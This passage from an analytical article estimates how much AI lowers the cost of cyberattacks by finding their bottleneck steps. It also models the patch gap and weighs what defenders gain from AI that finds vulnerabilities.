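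Their method has four stages:

1. Collect typical attacks. The team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven general patterns.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the steps that cost attackers most, from records of past attacks and from experts' estimates of relative cost.
3. Test how much AI reduces the cost of those steps.
4. Combine the results into a score for the whole attack.

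They compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods.

An AI can lower the cost of an attack much more by helping with the bottleneck than by helping with a cheap step. In an invented example, an attack costs $50,000 in time and tools: $1,000 to choose a target, $4,000 to find a flaw, $40,000 to build an exploit and $5,000 to use it without being caught. An AI that makes choosing the target 90% cheaper saves $900, less than 2% of the total. An AI that halves the cost of building the exploit saves $20,000, or 40%.

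If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to $2,000, the whole attack costs $12,000, and avoiding detection becomes the most expensive step. Further help with exploits can then save at most another $2,000. The inexperienced criminal who breached 14 companies with AI agents but failed to carry out the largest theft may have hit a similar limit.

The same reasoning applies to chances of success. A model can raise an 80% success rate by at most a quarter, but it can raise a 2% success rate up to fiftyfold. Bottlenecks also differ between people. The same model could save a week for an expert who can build exploits but is short of time, and enable a novice to build one for the first time.

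Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is out of date, but their criticism of testing is still relevant. They found that researchers paid much more attention to exploiting vulnerabilities than to steps such as evading detection and keeping access to a hacked system. As exploits get easier to produce, those neglected steps are more likely to be what stops a beginner.

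### What defenders gain

All of these measures can mislead if they count only what attackers gain. A model that finds flaws for criminals can find the same flaws for the people who maintain the software. If the maintainers find and fix them first, a criminal with an equally good model gains nothing from those flaws. OpenAI's Linux run produced patches for 948 vulnerabilities, but a test that counted only exploits would record it purely as a danger.

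The usual reply is that patches arrive late, which leaves attackers a patch gap to exploit. If users install an update at a steady rate, then

share still exposed = 0.5^(days to build an exploit / days for half of users to update)

Suppose that every 15 days, half of the users who haven't yet installed a patch install it. If an attacker needs 30 days to build an exploit from the patch, 25% of users are still exposed when the exploit is ready. If AI cuts that time to one day, 95% are still exposed. To get back to 25%, half of the remaining users would have to install the patch every 12 hours.

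Bottleneck analysis applies to defenders as well. Finding flaws used to be slow and expensive for them, but AI has made it much cheaper. The slow steps now are reviewing, releasing and installing fixes. Maintainers who already have a backlog of Anthropic's reports would gain little from more AI help with finding flaws, but could gain a lot from help with checking and testing fixes.

Restricting a model gives defenders time to work through such a backlog, but perhaps less than people expected. In May, Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) estimated that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would reach the wider market in 6 to 24 months. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after about five months.

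The balance probably differs by type of software. A browser that updates itself within days leaves attackers little time to use a published flaw, so its users may well end up safer. But a small company's website may run a plugin that nobody has updated for two years. That company doesn't benefit when AI helps someone write a patch faster, and it faces a new threat from beginners with AI agents.
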